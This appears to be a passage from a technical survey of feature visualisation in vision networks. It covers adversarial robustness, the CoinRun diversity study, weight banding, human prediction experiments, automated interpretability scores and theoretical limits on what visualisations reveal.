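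They then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds for each attack strength. Training with even weak $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which left accuracy almost unchanged, made the gradients smaller and sparser. Training with $\ell_2$ attacks did not make them sparser. Since Engstrom and colleagues used $\ell_2$ attacks, sparsity is unlikely to be the main reason their pictures were recognisable.

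The connection between robustness and readable gradients works in both directions. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have gradients that make sense to people, and the networks became more resistant to attacks. But stronger adversarial training does not always give better gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with separate estimates of the direction in which an image becomes more natural. The match improved with robustness at first, but on 64×64 ImageNet photographs both the match and accuracy declined in excessively robust networks.

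According to the paper, a network should resist changes that make an image unnatural but still respond to changes that turn one natural image into another. An attack that is too strong presumably suppresses the response to both kinds of change. This explanation fits the wider evidence better than one based on frequency alone, which does not account for the decline.

### Whether robust networks see as people do

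*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, warned that claims about robust networks and human vision rested mostly on visualisations, with no thorough study of people. Later experiments support these claims in part. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that differ greatly from a reference image but excite a unit about as strongly. Both people and other networks classified these images more accurately when they came from a robust ResNet-50 than when they came from an ordinary one.

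*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine robust networks and found that they resembled one another despite their different architectures, but did not resemble the visual cortex of macaques. Recognisable pictures from several robust networks may therefore reflect a solution that the networks share with each other but not with animals.

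Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust networks on images designed to make them disagree. They made each of the 1,008 images by searching a generator's inputs until one network confidently chose one class and a second network chose another. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed for it, whereas the majority vote of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

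The figure near 50% is partly a product of the test's design. The two networks always disagree, so exactly one of them matches each person's choice, and the average over all four networks has to be 50%. The more informative result is that none of the four did much better than the others, since a network that classified as people do could have scored about 86%, with its opponents scoring less. The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, are easier to interpret. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

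Reznik and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that optimised pixels directly, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust network's answer. Images that two robust networks classified differently were often unrecognisable. Adversarial training therefore makes readable pictures more likely but does not guarantee them, even for digits. It constrains the network only near the training images, and a search for a strong response usually goes far from them.

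### Training data and the CoinRun experiment

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) varied the training data of a small convolutional network that played CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The network learned by trial and error from rewards. It processed one 64×64 colour image at a time through five convolutional layers, then output an action and an estimate of the chance of success. A program generates CoinRun's levels at random, so the researchers could choose how many different levels the network trained on.

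They trained two networks at each of seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. For each network, they used attribution to find eight features (combinations of channels in the third convolutional layer) that mattered to the estimate of success, and illustrated each with patches of real game images. Two researchers independently judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect made sense. For example, a background object should not affect the estimate. The table shows averages of the published results.

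| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one lasted, and its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so performance on those levels would not have revealed the difference.

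The ratings are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the displays, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. These problems probably don't explain a rise from about 15% to about 85%, however. The main network's features also passed a stronger test. When the researchers edited its weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures changed little. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.2%, so the network had other ways to detect them.

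Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction only if the training data are diverse enough at that level, and that they usually do form when this condition is met. They call this the *diversity hypothesis*. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the interpretable features were about objects. The game has only a few visual textures, and the early layers seemed to have memorised particular arrangements of coloured pixels. The researchers consider the hypothesis highly unproven. In their experiment, training on more levels also made the network better at new levels, so diversity may matter only because it prevents overfitting.

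These results concern patches of real images. Activation maximisation produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer, even in the network trained on the most varied levels. More jitter, different objectives, noise and randomly generated textures did not help, nor did a brief attempt at adversarial training. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the network can recognise each object in the game from a few pixels, and that such shortcuts respond unpredictably to images unlike any in the game. MNIST digits are also easy to classify, so an unreadable picture from the example network might have the same cause.

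Punjabi and Katsaggelos (2017), in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, trained VGG-16 on four ImageNet classes and used activation maximisation to compute class images during training, with the same search settings throughout. After four passes through the training images, the network classified 83% of held-out images correctly. Its picture for "tree frog" was a series of green lines, and the one for "flamingo" was some pink shapes. Accuracy eventually reached 93%, and the pictures became more complex but still did not look much like their classes. Pictures from a VGG-16 trained on all 1,000 classes showed frog eyes and flamingo necks. They concluded that a network learns features only as complex as its task requires, since colour helps a lot in telling a flamingo from a hamburger.

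This agrees with Dreyer and colleagues, who found clearer units in networks trained on finer distinctions. However, the 1,000-class network also had more than 200 times as many training images, so the number of classes may not be the cause. A fairer comparison would keep the number of images fixed. On MNIST, one could train one network on 12,000 images of two digits and another on 12,000 images of all ten, then compare the pictures for a digit that appears in both.

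### Pooling and weight banding

Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, studied an effect of architecture that is visible in the weights. They compressed each filter's input channels into three colours, as described earlier, and found horizontal stripes across nearly all the filters in the last convolutional layer of Inception V1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. These three networks pool their last convolutional layer before the final dense layers. AlexNet, which had no stripes, instead connects a dense layer to every position.

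The researchers suggest that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise destroy. Suppose one channel detects blue sky and another detects grass. Each channel's average over all positions stays the same when the photograph is turned upside down. A filter that responds to sky above grass would have a different average for each orientation. Such a filter needs different weights in different rows but not in different columns, so it looks striped.

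To test this, they built a simpler network that reliably produced stripes and retrained it on ImageNet with one change at a time:

| Change | Stripes in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal |
| Training images rotated by 90° | Vertical |
| No average pooling before the dense layer | None |
| Averaging along each row only, so that height survives | None, but stripes in the layer before |

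The rotation is the most convincing test, because it changes only the direction of "up". It rules out a programming error and shows that the stripes depend on the layout of photographs. Removing the pooling is a less controlled test, because it also multiplied the parameters of the dense layer by 49 and the network overfitted. Averaging along rows needed only seven times as many parameters, but stripes remained in the earlier layer, which surprised the researchers and does not obviously follow from their explanation. Rotation had the same effect in Inception V1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in the first two but not in VGG-19.

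The example network has no global pooling, and each logit has a separate weight for each channel at each of the 4×4 positions, so there is less need for its second-layer filters to encode vertical position. Averaging each channel over all positions would reduce the last layer from 2,570 parameters to 170. The network would then have to distinguish a 6 from a 9 by the arrangement of strokes within its filters. It is uncertain whether stripes would appear, because a digit's horizontal layout also matters.

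### Depth, filter size and activation function

Hilton and colleagues changed several parts of a standard game-playing network to make it easier to interpret. Reducing its 12 convolutional layers to 5 seemed to help most, by concentrating the object detectors in one layer instead of spreading them over several. They report no ratings for the deeper network, so this is only an impression. The effect of depth may also depend on the training data. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a similar five-layer network, trained on another game, that failed to learn a successful strategy from the usual few hundred levels and needed an unlimited supply.

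A fair test of architecture is difficult, because one change usually brings others with it. Zeiler and Fergus improved AlexNet's first-layer filters by reducing their width, but they reduced the stride at the same time. The example network has similar complications:

| Change to the example network | What else changes |
|---|---|
| 3×3 filters instead of 5×5 | A second-layer neuron's receptive field shrinks from 14×14 to 8×8, and the last layer grows from 2,570 parameters to 4,010 |
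| A third convolutional layer with 3×3 filters | Its neurons have a 24×24 receptive field, large enough for a whole digit |
| Average pooling instead of max pooling | The search receives a smoother gradient |
| Another activation function instead of ReLU | The gradient in the search changes, as well as the features that the network learns |

A picture of a third-layer neuron might therefore show a complete 3 simply because the neuron can respond to a larger area. One could separate the effects of depth and area by comparing this picture with one of a second-layer neuron in a network whose filters are wide enough to give the same receptive field.

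### A procedure for the example network

A researcher can test any of these choices on MNIST as follows, taking adversarial training as the example.

1. *Change one choice.* Train the example network normally and with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 0.1. In the larger MNIST network of Tsipras and colleagues, attacks of this size did not lower accuracy on unaltered digits. Keep the data, the number of passes through it and the step size the same.
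2. *Train several seeds.* Train five networks of each kind from different random weights. Use the same five sets of starting weights for both kinds if the change leaves the network's shape intact.
3. *Fix the search.* Use the same starting images, image norm, jitter and number of steps for every network. Adversarial training shrinks gradients, so rescale each gradient to the same length before taking a step. Otherwise the search on the robust networks covers less distance and may stop too early.
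4. *Visualise everything.* With 24 channels and 10 logits, ten networks give 340 pictures. Run the search again without jitter, to check that the result does not depend on that setting.
5. *Rate the pictures blind.* Mix the pictures and have people rate them without knowing which network each came from. Average the ratings to get one score per network, because pictures from the same network are not independent.
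6. *Compare the difference with chance.* If training made no difference, all five robust networks would score higher than all five ordinary ones only once in 252 times. With three of each, it would happen once in 20 times.
7. *Report accuracy alongside the pictures.* Measure it on both unaltered and attacked digits. If the change lowers accuracy on unaltered digits, add a third group of ordinary networks and stop their training at the same lower accuracy. If their pictures improve as much, robustness is probably not the cause.

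## Whether the pictures help people predict a unit's behaviour

People can rate a picture as clear and still misunderstand the unit, so a stricter test is whether they can predict its behaviour. Researchers show a person pictures for one unit, then two new images, and ask which of the two activates the unit more. Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so a much higher score means the person learned something from the pictures.

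### Computed pictures against real images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network. They used channels of Inception V1 and computed the pictures with the method from *Feature Visualization*. A typical trial went as follows:

1. One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly excite a channel, and the other side showed nine that drive its response as low as possible. The 18 images were either all computed or all real.
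2. Two more photographs appeared in the middle, one from each extreme of the channel's responses.
3. The participant chose the photograph that should excite the channel, said how confident they were, and then saw the correct answer.

Ten people who knew about convolutional networks tried to predict the behaviour of 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with computed pictures, 92% with real images and close to 50% with neither. With real images they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster than with computed pictures. The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the real images only as a simple baseline.

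If a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. Under this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with computed pictures and 84% with real images.

A second experiment had 23 participants, and the 13 without any expertise did about as well as the experts. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues repeated the original comparison online with 260 people. In both studies, participants did worse with computed pictures than participants in the original experiment had.

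| Experiment | Computed pictures | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Second laboratory experiment, same display | 72% | 91% |
| Online repeat | 65% | 84% |
| Second laboratory experiment, one strongly exciting image only | about 65% | 73% |

Real images were also more helpful for the nine of the original 45 channels that were hand-picked because they looked interpretable, so the choice of channels does not explain the gap. Some individual channels were exceptions. For one channel, nine of the ten participants were right with computed pictures and only four with real images, while for another the numbers were reversed.

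A participant could answer correctly without understanding what excites the channel. A few people said they worked by elimination, choosing the other photograph if one clearly matched the images that lower the response.

### Which part of an image matters

As with the grass detector described earlier, top-activating images can contain much besides the feature that excites the unit. A computed picture should contain only what raises the response, so it ought to be better for predicting what happens when someone covers part of a photograph. The 2021 paper tested this, again on Inception V1:

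1. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites a channel.
2. They tried a plain square, 40% as wide as the photograph, in every position and measured the channel's response.
3. They showed participants two copies, one with the square where the response was lowest and one where it was highest.
4. Participants chose the copy that they thought excited the channel more.

The experiment covered 18 channels. Each of five groups had 50 people and saw a different kind of reference image.

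| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine computed pictures | 67% |
| Nine real images | 66–67% |
| Five real images and four computed pictures | 66–67% |
| Nine real images, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the group without pictures differed significantly from the others. That group beat chance because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy in which the square covers the plainer area. People who saw the pictures scored about seven points higher than those who did not, and about four points higher than either rule. Carelessness probably does not explain the small gain, because the two lead authors took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants.

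This is evidence against the claim that computed pictures are especially good at isolating causes, but the task may have been one where no picture could help much. Even people who could see which patch mattered most in each reference image did no better. In some photographs, the channel's activation also differed little between the two positions of the square, and accuracy tended to be higher where it differed more.

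### Comparing networks

Larger and more accurate networks might have units that are easier to understand, for instance because there are enough units for each feature to have its own. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original two-choice task to compare nine networks. The networks ranged in size from Inception V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 answers per unit.

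With real images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network did better than Inception V1, which was almost ten years old, and the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. Computed pictures helped less than real images in every network where the researchers tried both. They did not compute pictures for the transformers because they knew of no method they could justify.

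The computed pictures for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 were much more helpful than those for the ordinary ResNet-50, so their recognisable appearance reflects something useful, although real images were still more helpful.

Settings chosen for Inception V1 did not suit other networks, and poor tuning could have put computed pictures at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore tuned the search separately for each unit, using the strongest diversity term with which the pictures still excited the unit at least as much as any real image did. This is fair to all the networks, but it may not give the most readable pictures, because a strong diversity term can add irrelevant detail.

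People were also poor at judging when to trust a computed picture. With real images, their confident answers were correct more often than their less confident ones for almost all the networks, but with computed pictures this was true for two networks at most.

### Automated judges

Testing every unit in Inception V1 this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. A program that predicts people's answers would be much cheaper. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used LPIPS, a standard measure of image similarity, to answer the same questions. LPIPS matched human judgements fairly well for the early layers of a ResNet-50 but less well for later ones.

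Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), used a newer measure, DreamSim, which its developers had trained to agree with people about which images look alike. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the reference images that excite a unit most and least, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between an image and a set. The program's probability of answering correctly is

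$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. If the four similarities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, in that order, the bracket equals 0.3, and an $\alpha$ of 6 gives a probability of 86%. The average over 20 such questions is the unit's *Machine Interpretability Score*.

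The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 for individual units, close to the 0.82 that the researchers estimated as the maximum possible given the noise in the human data. To test the score on new units, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units for Inception V1 and ResNet-50, then recruited 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation because the researchers made the predictions before collecting people's answers.

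They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using real images as references. Inception V1 scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). Wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the idea that when a layer has more units, fewer features have to share a unit.

In a ResNet-50, the score peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network's accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Even before training, the score was above chance, apparently because many units responded to colour. People may therefore be able to predict the behaviour of a unit that has learned nothing, so a high score does not mean that the unit does anything useful.

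Using their own measures, such as clarity, Dreyer and colleagues instead found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks were usually *less* interpretable. Clarity uses only a unit's top-activating images, while the two-choice task also uses the images that activate it least. The choice of layers may also have contributed to the disagreement, which is a reason not to rank networks by a single automated score.

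An automated judge also needs to be checked against people for each new use. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) found that automated measures of explanations for individual decisions did not reflect what helped people. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel warn that networks trained to score well with an automated judge could do so while remaining hard to understand.

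### Objections to the tests

Both tasks use images from the extremes of a unit's responses, which makes the tasks easier. Borowski and colleagues acknowledged this, and the 2023 study included harder questions for two networks. When the new photographs came from around the 99th percentile of a unit's responses instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply with real images and almost to chance with computed pictures. The harder questions therefore did not favour computed pictures, and neither kind of reference image did much to help people predict a unit's more ordinary responses.

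Real images might also have an unfair advantage when the questions are about real images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable, but neither task tests whether the pictures help someone investigate how a network fails on unusual images. The computed pictures also excited the channels about ten times as strongly as the real images. When the researchers stopped the search early to match the real images' level of excitation, the pictures contained hardly any meaningful features.

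The argument about causes is harder to dismiss. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers, whose top-activating images would probably show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether feathers, beaks or the sky mattered. A viewer who wrongly believed that the unit detects birds would still answer correctly in the two-choice task by choosing the photograph of a bird. Covering part of the photograph was meant to expose such mistakes, but a square that hides 16% of the image often cannot separate an eye from a face. A more precise test would ask people to choose between a feather on its own and a bird with its feathers hidden.

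Newer methods may also have made these results out of date, since all the experiments above used the 2017 method. The MACO and VITAL studies described earlier used the task with partly covered photographs, and people did better with the new pictures than with the older kind. But according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), three groups in the MACO study saw computed pictures and the fourth saw none, so the study cannot show whether MACO's pictures are better than real images. VITAL's results likewise compare different kinds of computed picture.

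Recent work has tended to measure readability instead of prediction. In the study of EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues also asked their raters to describe what each set of pictures had in common, and measured how closely the descriptions agreed. Raters could agree on "birds" and still be wrong about a unit that detects feathers. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) used no participants, relying instead on the human labels in Broden and on similarities computed by CLIP.

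None of these studies used a network as small as the example network. The closest is the 2023 work with LPIPS, which also studied a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, but it checked its automated judge against human answers about ImageNet networks.

With 30 answers for each of the 16 second-layer channels, a test on the example network would take only 480 answers per kind of picture. The researcher would have to choose pairs of digits with similar amounts of ink, because a channel's total response may depend heavily on ink, and people could then succeed just by picking the thicker digit. The covering square would also have to be smaller, because at 40% of the image's width it would be 11 pixels wide and could hide almost a third of the box that contains the digit.

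## When the pictures mislead

People can often use pictures to predict which of two extreme photographs excites a unit more, but the pictures could still misrepresent what the network does with ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its pictures no longer reflect its behaviour, while its accuracy barely changes. Few developers have a reason to do this, so a more practical concern is whether the pictures are reliable for an unaltered network, which Geirhos and colleagues studied with an experiment and a set of proofs.

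### Comparing pictures with photographs, layer by layer

The experiment used the class outputs of an unaltered Inception V1 because it is clear what those units should detect. A good picture for a cat output should contain features such as fur and paws, so it should excite many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. If it excites different units, it achieves a high score in a different way from the photographs.

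Suppose a class score is the sum of ten earlier units' responses. Photographs of the class produce a response of about 1 in each unit, for a score of about 10. A computed image that produces a response of 30 in one unit and none in the others scores higher, but it reveals little about how the network recognises the photographs.

At each layer, the researchers measured three similarities:

- *Same class:* how similarly the network processes two photographs of one class. This is the most they would expect from a good picture.
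- *Different classes:* how similarly it processes photographs of two different classes. This is the level for unrelated images.
- *Picture and class:* how similarly it processes the computed picture for a class and photographs of that class.

They used Spearman's rank correlation. Since it depends only on the order of the activations, a computed picture loses nothing by exciting the whole layer more strongly than a photograph would. They then rescaled the results:

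$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{picture}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}} .$$

The score is 1 if the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the similarity at some layer were 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.21 between the picture and photographs of its class, the score would be 0.1.

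Inception V1 has 138 layers and sublayers, and comparing every pair of validation images at all of them would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues made only a fraction of the possible comparisons. They chose ten classes at random, computed ten pictures for each and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stayed near 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that photographs of cats were no more similar there to computed pictures of cats than to photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. The score rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because the search maximises an output at the end of the network, and the rise does not show that the network processed the computed pictures in the same way as the photographs. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

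The researchers would accept a mismatch between the pictures and photographs in the layers that detect edges and textures, but they argue that the two should match in the middle and later layers, where units respond to complex patterns and parts of objects. They conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

### Other reasons for a low score

A reviewer suggested that the pictures might fail simply because they are unlike the training images. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the same-class and different-class similarities with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but a network's accuracy is typically 10 to 15 percentage points lower on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. If unfamiliarity alone explained the failure, photographs of the same class in these sets should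 also have had low similarity inside the network. Except in the last few layers, they were still much more similar to one another than the computed pictures were to ImageNet photographs. However, the computed pictures may differ from the training images far more than anything in NINCO does.

The experiment does not rule out that the layout of the pictures also lowers the score. The correlation compares activations position by position, and the largest layer has 802,816 values, from 64 channels with 112×112 positions each. Photographs tend to have one main object near the centre, while a computed class image often repeats parts of the object across the frame. Two images could therefore activate the same channels in different places and get a low correlation. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout.

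The scores are also less precise at layers where the gap between same-class and different-class similarity is small. If photographs of the same class have a similarity of 0.215 and those of different classes 0.200, an error of 0.003 in the picture's similarity changes the score by 0.2. The researchers dropped layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers, which reduces the problem. Such errors are unlikely to explain a run of scores near 0 across two thirds of the network.

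The result covers only the output units of one network, using pictures made with the 2017 method. Applying the check to a channel inside the network would require a substitute for the class photographs, such as the images that activate the channel most.

### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The proofs address the more general problem of how much anyone can learn about a function from its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function $f$ that gives each image a response between 0 and 1. They assume an ideal visualisation that provides the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with the values of those responses. This assumption is generous, because a real search may stop at a local maximum. A viewer then uses the two images and their responses to predict the response to any other image.

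One prediction is always available. If the viewer guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, the error is never more than half the range. The main theorem says that, without strong knowledge about the unit, no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. Let $g(x)$ be the viewer's prediction for image $x$. For any unit and any way of turning pictures into predictions, there is a unit with exactly the same visualisation for which

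$$\max_x \lvert f(x) - g(x)\rvert \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2} .$$

The proof needs only two simple functions. For a single input between 0 and 1, they can be

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x) .$$

The first function stays at 0 until the input $x$ reaches ½ and then rises to 1. The second rises to 1 by ½ and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at $x$ = 0 and a maximum of 1 at $x$ = 1, so the visualisation can be the same for both. But at ½ the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction the viewer makes there is wrong by at least ½ for one of them. The viewer cannot tell whether the response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The problem would remain if the flat parts sloped very slightly, so that each function had only one highest and one lowest point.

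The table shows what a viewer can reliably predict from the visualisation, given different kinds of knowledge about the unit.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | The response, exactly or approximately | Whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is part of a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
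| Its response changes no faster than a known rate $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is piecewise affine, with straight sections joined together, as in a ReLU network | No | No |
| It is monotonic: raising an input always moves the response the same way, if at all | No | No |
| It is convex: it never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with two or more inputs | No | No |
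| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that, for nearly every unit in the class, another unit in that class has the same visualisation but behaves differently enough to make the viewer's method fail. Some predictions may still succeed. The proven limit is weaker for convex functions, where the viewer's error on the other unit is guaranteed to be at least a quarter of the range, rather than at least half.

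A limit on the rate of change helps only if it is strict. If the images with the highest and lowest responses are as far apart as possible and the responses span the full range, the proof applies whenever $L$ is 2 or more. With $L$ below 2, moving every pixel by 4 on the scale from 0 to 255 can change the response by at most about 3% of its range. Adversarially trained networks should come closer to this than ordinary ones, because a low rate of change goes with resistance to small attacks. This may be one reason people found the pictures from a robust ResNet-50 more helpful.

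The affine row is the most surprising, because the weights of a linear unit describe it completely. A small example shows how the picture can still lose them. Suppose two units each receive two pixels, $a$ and $b$, with values from 0 to 1:

| Pixels ($a$, $b$) | $0.9a + 0.1b$ | $0.1a + 0.9b$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units respond least to two blank pixels and most to two fully inked ones, so their pictures are identical. Yet the first unit depends almost entirely on $a$ and the second almost entirely on $b$. The published proof uses a different pair of functions and includes the mistaken claim that a viewer can always recover an affine function whose minimum is at (0, 0). The two units here are a counterexample, so the affine case is slightly worse than claimed.

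The pictures do not show the weights here because both pixels reach their upper limit. If the search fixes the norm of the image at 1, the best inputs are about (0.99, 0.11) for the first unit and (0.11, 0.99) for the second, which are proportional to the weights. Erhan and colleagues also fixed the norm in 2009, but at a different value. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a constraint can make affine functions predictable. The constraint does not guarantee this for a unit deep inside a ReLU network, whose response is a different affine function in each region of image space.

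### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorems prove that misleading units can exist, but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions, not strange ones that gradient descent would never find. The two functions above support this, because each needs only one ReLU neuron. But the researchers accept that the training data may make such functions more or less likely. Estimating how likely would require a detailed theory of which networks training produces, and they leave this as an open problem.

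The row for trained networks does not settle the matter, because the definition requires only that the function minimises the average error for *some* distribution of data. The data need not be photographs, and gradient descent need not find the function.

The theorems also set a demanding standard, because they measure the error at the worst possible image. A viewer could be right about nearly every photograph and still fail. This matters less for the examples above, because their functions also differ on average. Averaged over all inputs, $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ by half the range, and the two affine units differ by about a quarter of it.

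The two-choice task provides direct evidence about trained networks, and people did better than chance on it with computed pictures. Geirhos and colleagues say this does not contradict the theorems, because a viewer who beats chance for one function must do worse than chance for another. They add that the viewer currently cannot know in advance which kind of function a picture describes.

This reply is correct but gives equal weight to functions that training produces and functions that it never would. The theorems also extend to top-activating photographs, since two functions can share the same ten best images and differ elsewhere, so the theorems cannot explain why real images helped people more than computed pictures did. The layer-by-layer check offers a possible explanation, because the network processes a real image as it does other real images. But the check covered output units, while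 the experiments with people used channels inside the network.

The theorems do fit another result from those experiments, that computed pictures hardly helped when the photographs produced responses just below a unit's strongest. An image at the maximum may be a fair guide to other images near the maximum but a poor one to the rest.

If simpler functions are easier to predict, people should also find pictures of simpler units more helpful. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception V1 that had human scores. They started a search from each of the 20 photographs that most excited a unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to have higher human scores (correlation −0.36). The relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and they found no relationship between the scores and how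 far the search strayed from a straight line. They call the evidence preliminary, but suggest building networks that are closer to linear to make their pictures more reliable.

### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploration, but not for confirmation. A researcher can look at a picture to get an idea of what a unit might detect, but the picture cannot confirm that idea, because many different units could have produced the same picture.

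For example, the visualised dumbbells have arms attached. To confirm that the network relies on the arms, a researcher would have to remove them from photographs and measure the change in the dumbbell score. The people who solved the MNIST challenge formed hypotheses from the neuron pictures, then confirmed them with interventions.

The researchers also advise combining pictures with other methods, including real images from the dataset, though they warn that someone can manipulate a network's top-activating images too. They advise against relying on feature visualisation when an outside party, such as a regulator, audits a network that someone else trained, because the auditor cannot assume that the network is unaltered.

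Their last recommendation is that developers of new visualisation methods should run the layer-by-layer check and report the result. Like the randomisation tests for attribution maps, the check can expose a bad method but cannot prove that a method is good. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass, and a unit detects only the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check and still mislead the viewer about what the unit detects.

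### Newer methods and the check

One newer method has passed a version of the check. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a search that starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise, and maximises

$$h(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\lVert \Phi(\tau(x)) - \Phi(\tau(x_0))\rVert .$$

Here $h$ is the unit's activation, $\Phi$ gives the activations of an early layer, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, applied identically to both images. The penalty keeps the new image's early-layer activations close to those of the photograph. The result looks like the photograph with some details exaggerated.

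The researchers compared activations using Pearson correlation, averaged across the layers. Ordinary feature visualisations did badly, as they had in the original experiment. Accentuated images of a class matched photographs of that class better than the photographs matched one another. With no penalty, the images became more like ordinary feature visualisations. With a very strong penalty, they matched well in early layers but worse in later ones.

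A simple model explains how an image can score higher than real photographs. Suppose half the variation in a photograph's activations comes from features that all photographs of the class share, and half from details of its own. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while an image with only the shared features has a correlation of about 0.71 with each. A high score may therefore mean that the image is typical of its class, not that the network processes it more naturally than a photograph.

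Part of the success also comes from the method's design, because the search starts from a photograph and the penalty keeps an early layer's activations close to those the photograph produces. An accentuated image can mislead even when it looks natural. The researchers took a photograph of an iguana and accentuated the classes that it excited least, including "school bus". The search added features of a bus, although the network had detected no evidence of one in the photograph. To prevent this mistake, they recommend using an attribution map to hide regions that did not excite the unit in the original. They scale the map against many other photographs, so that an image with no relevant region can be hidden entirely.

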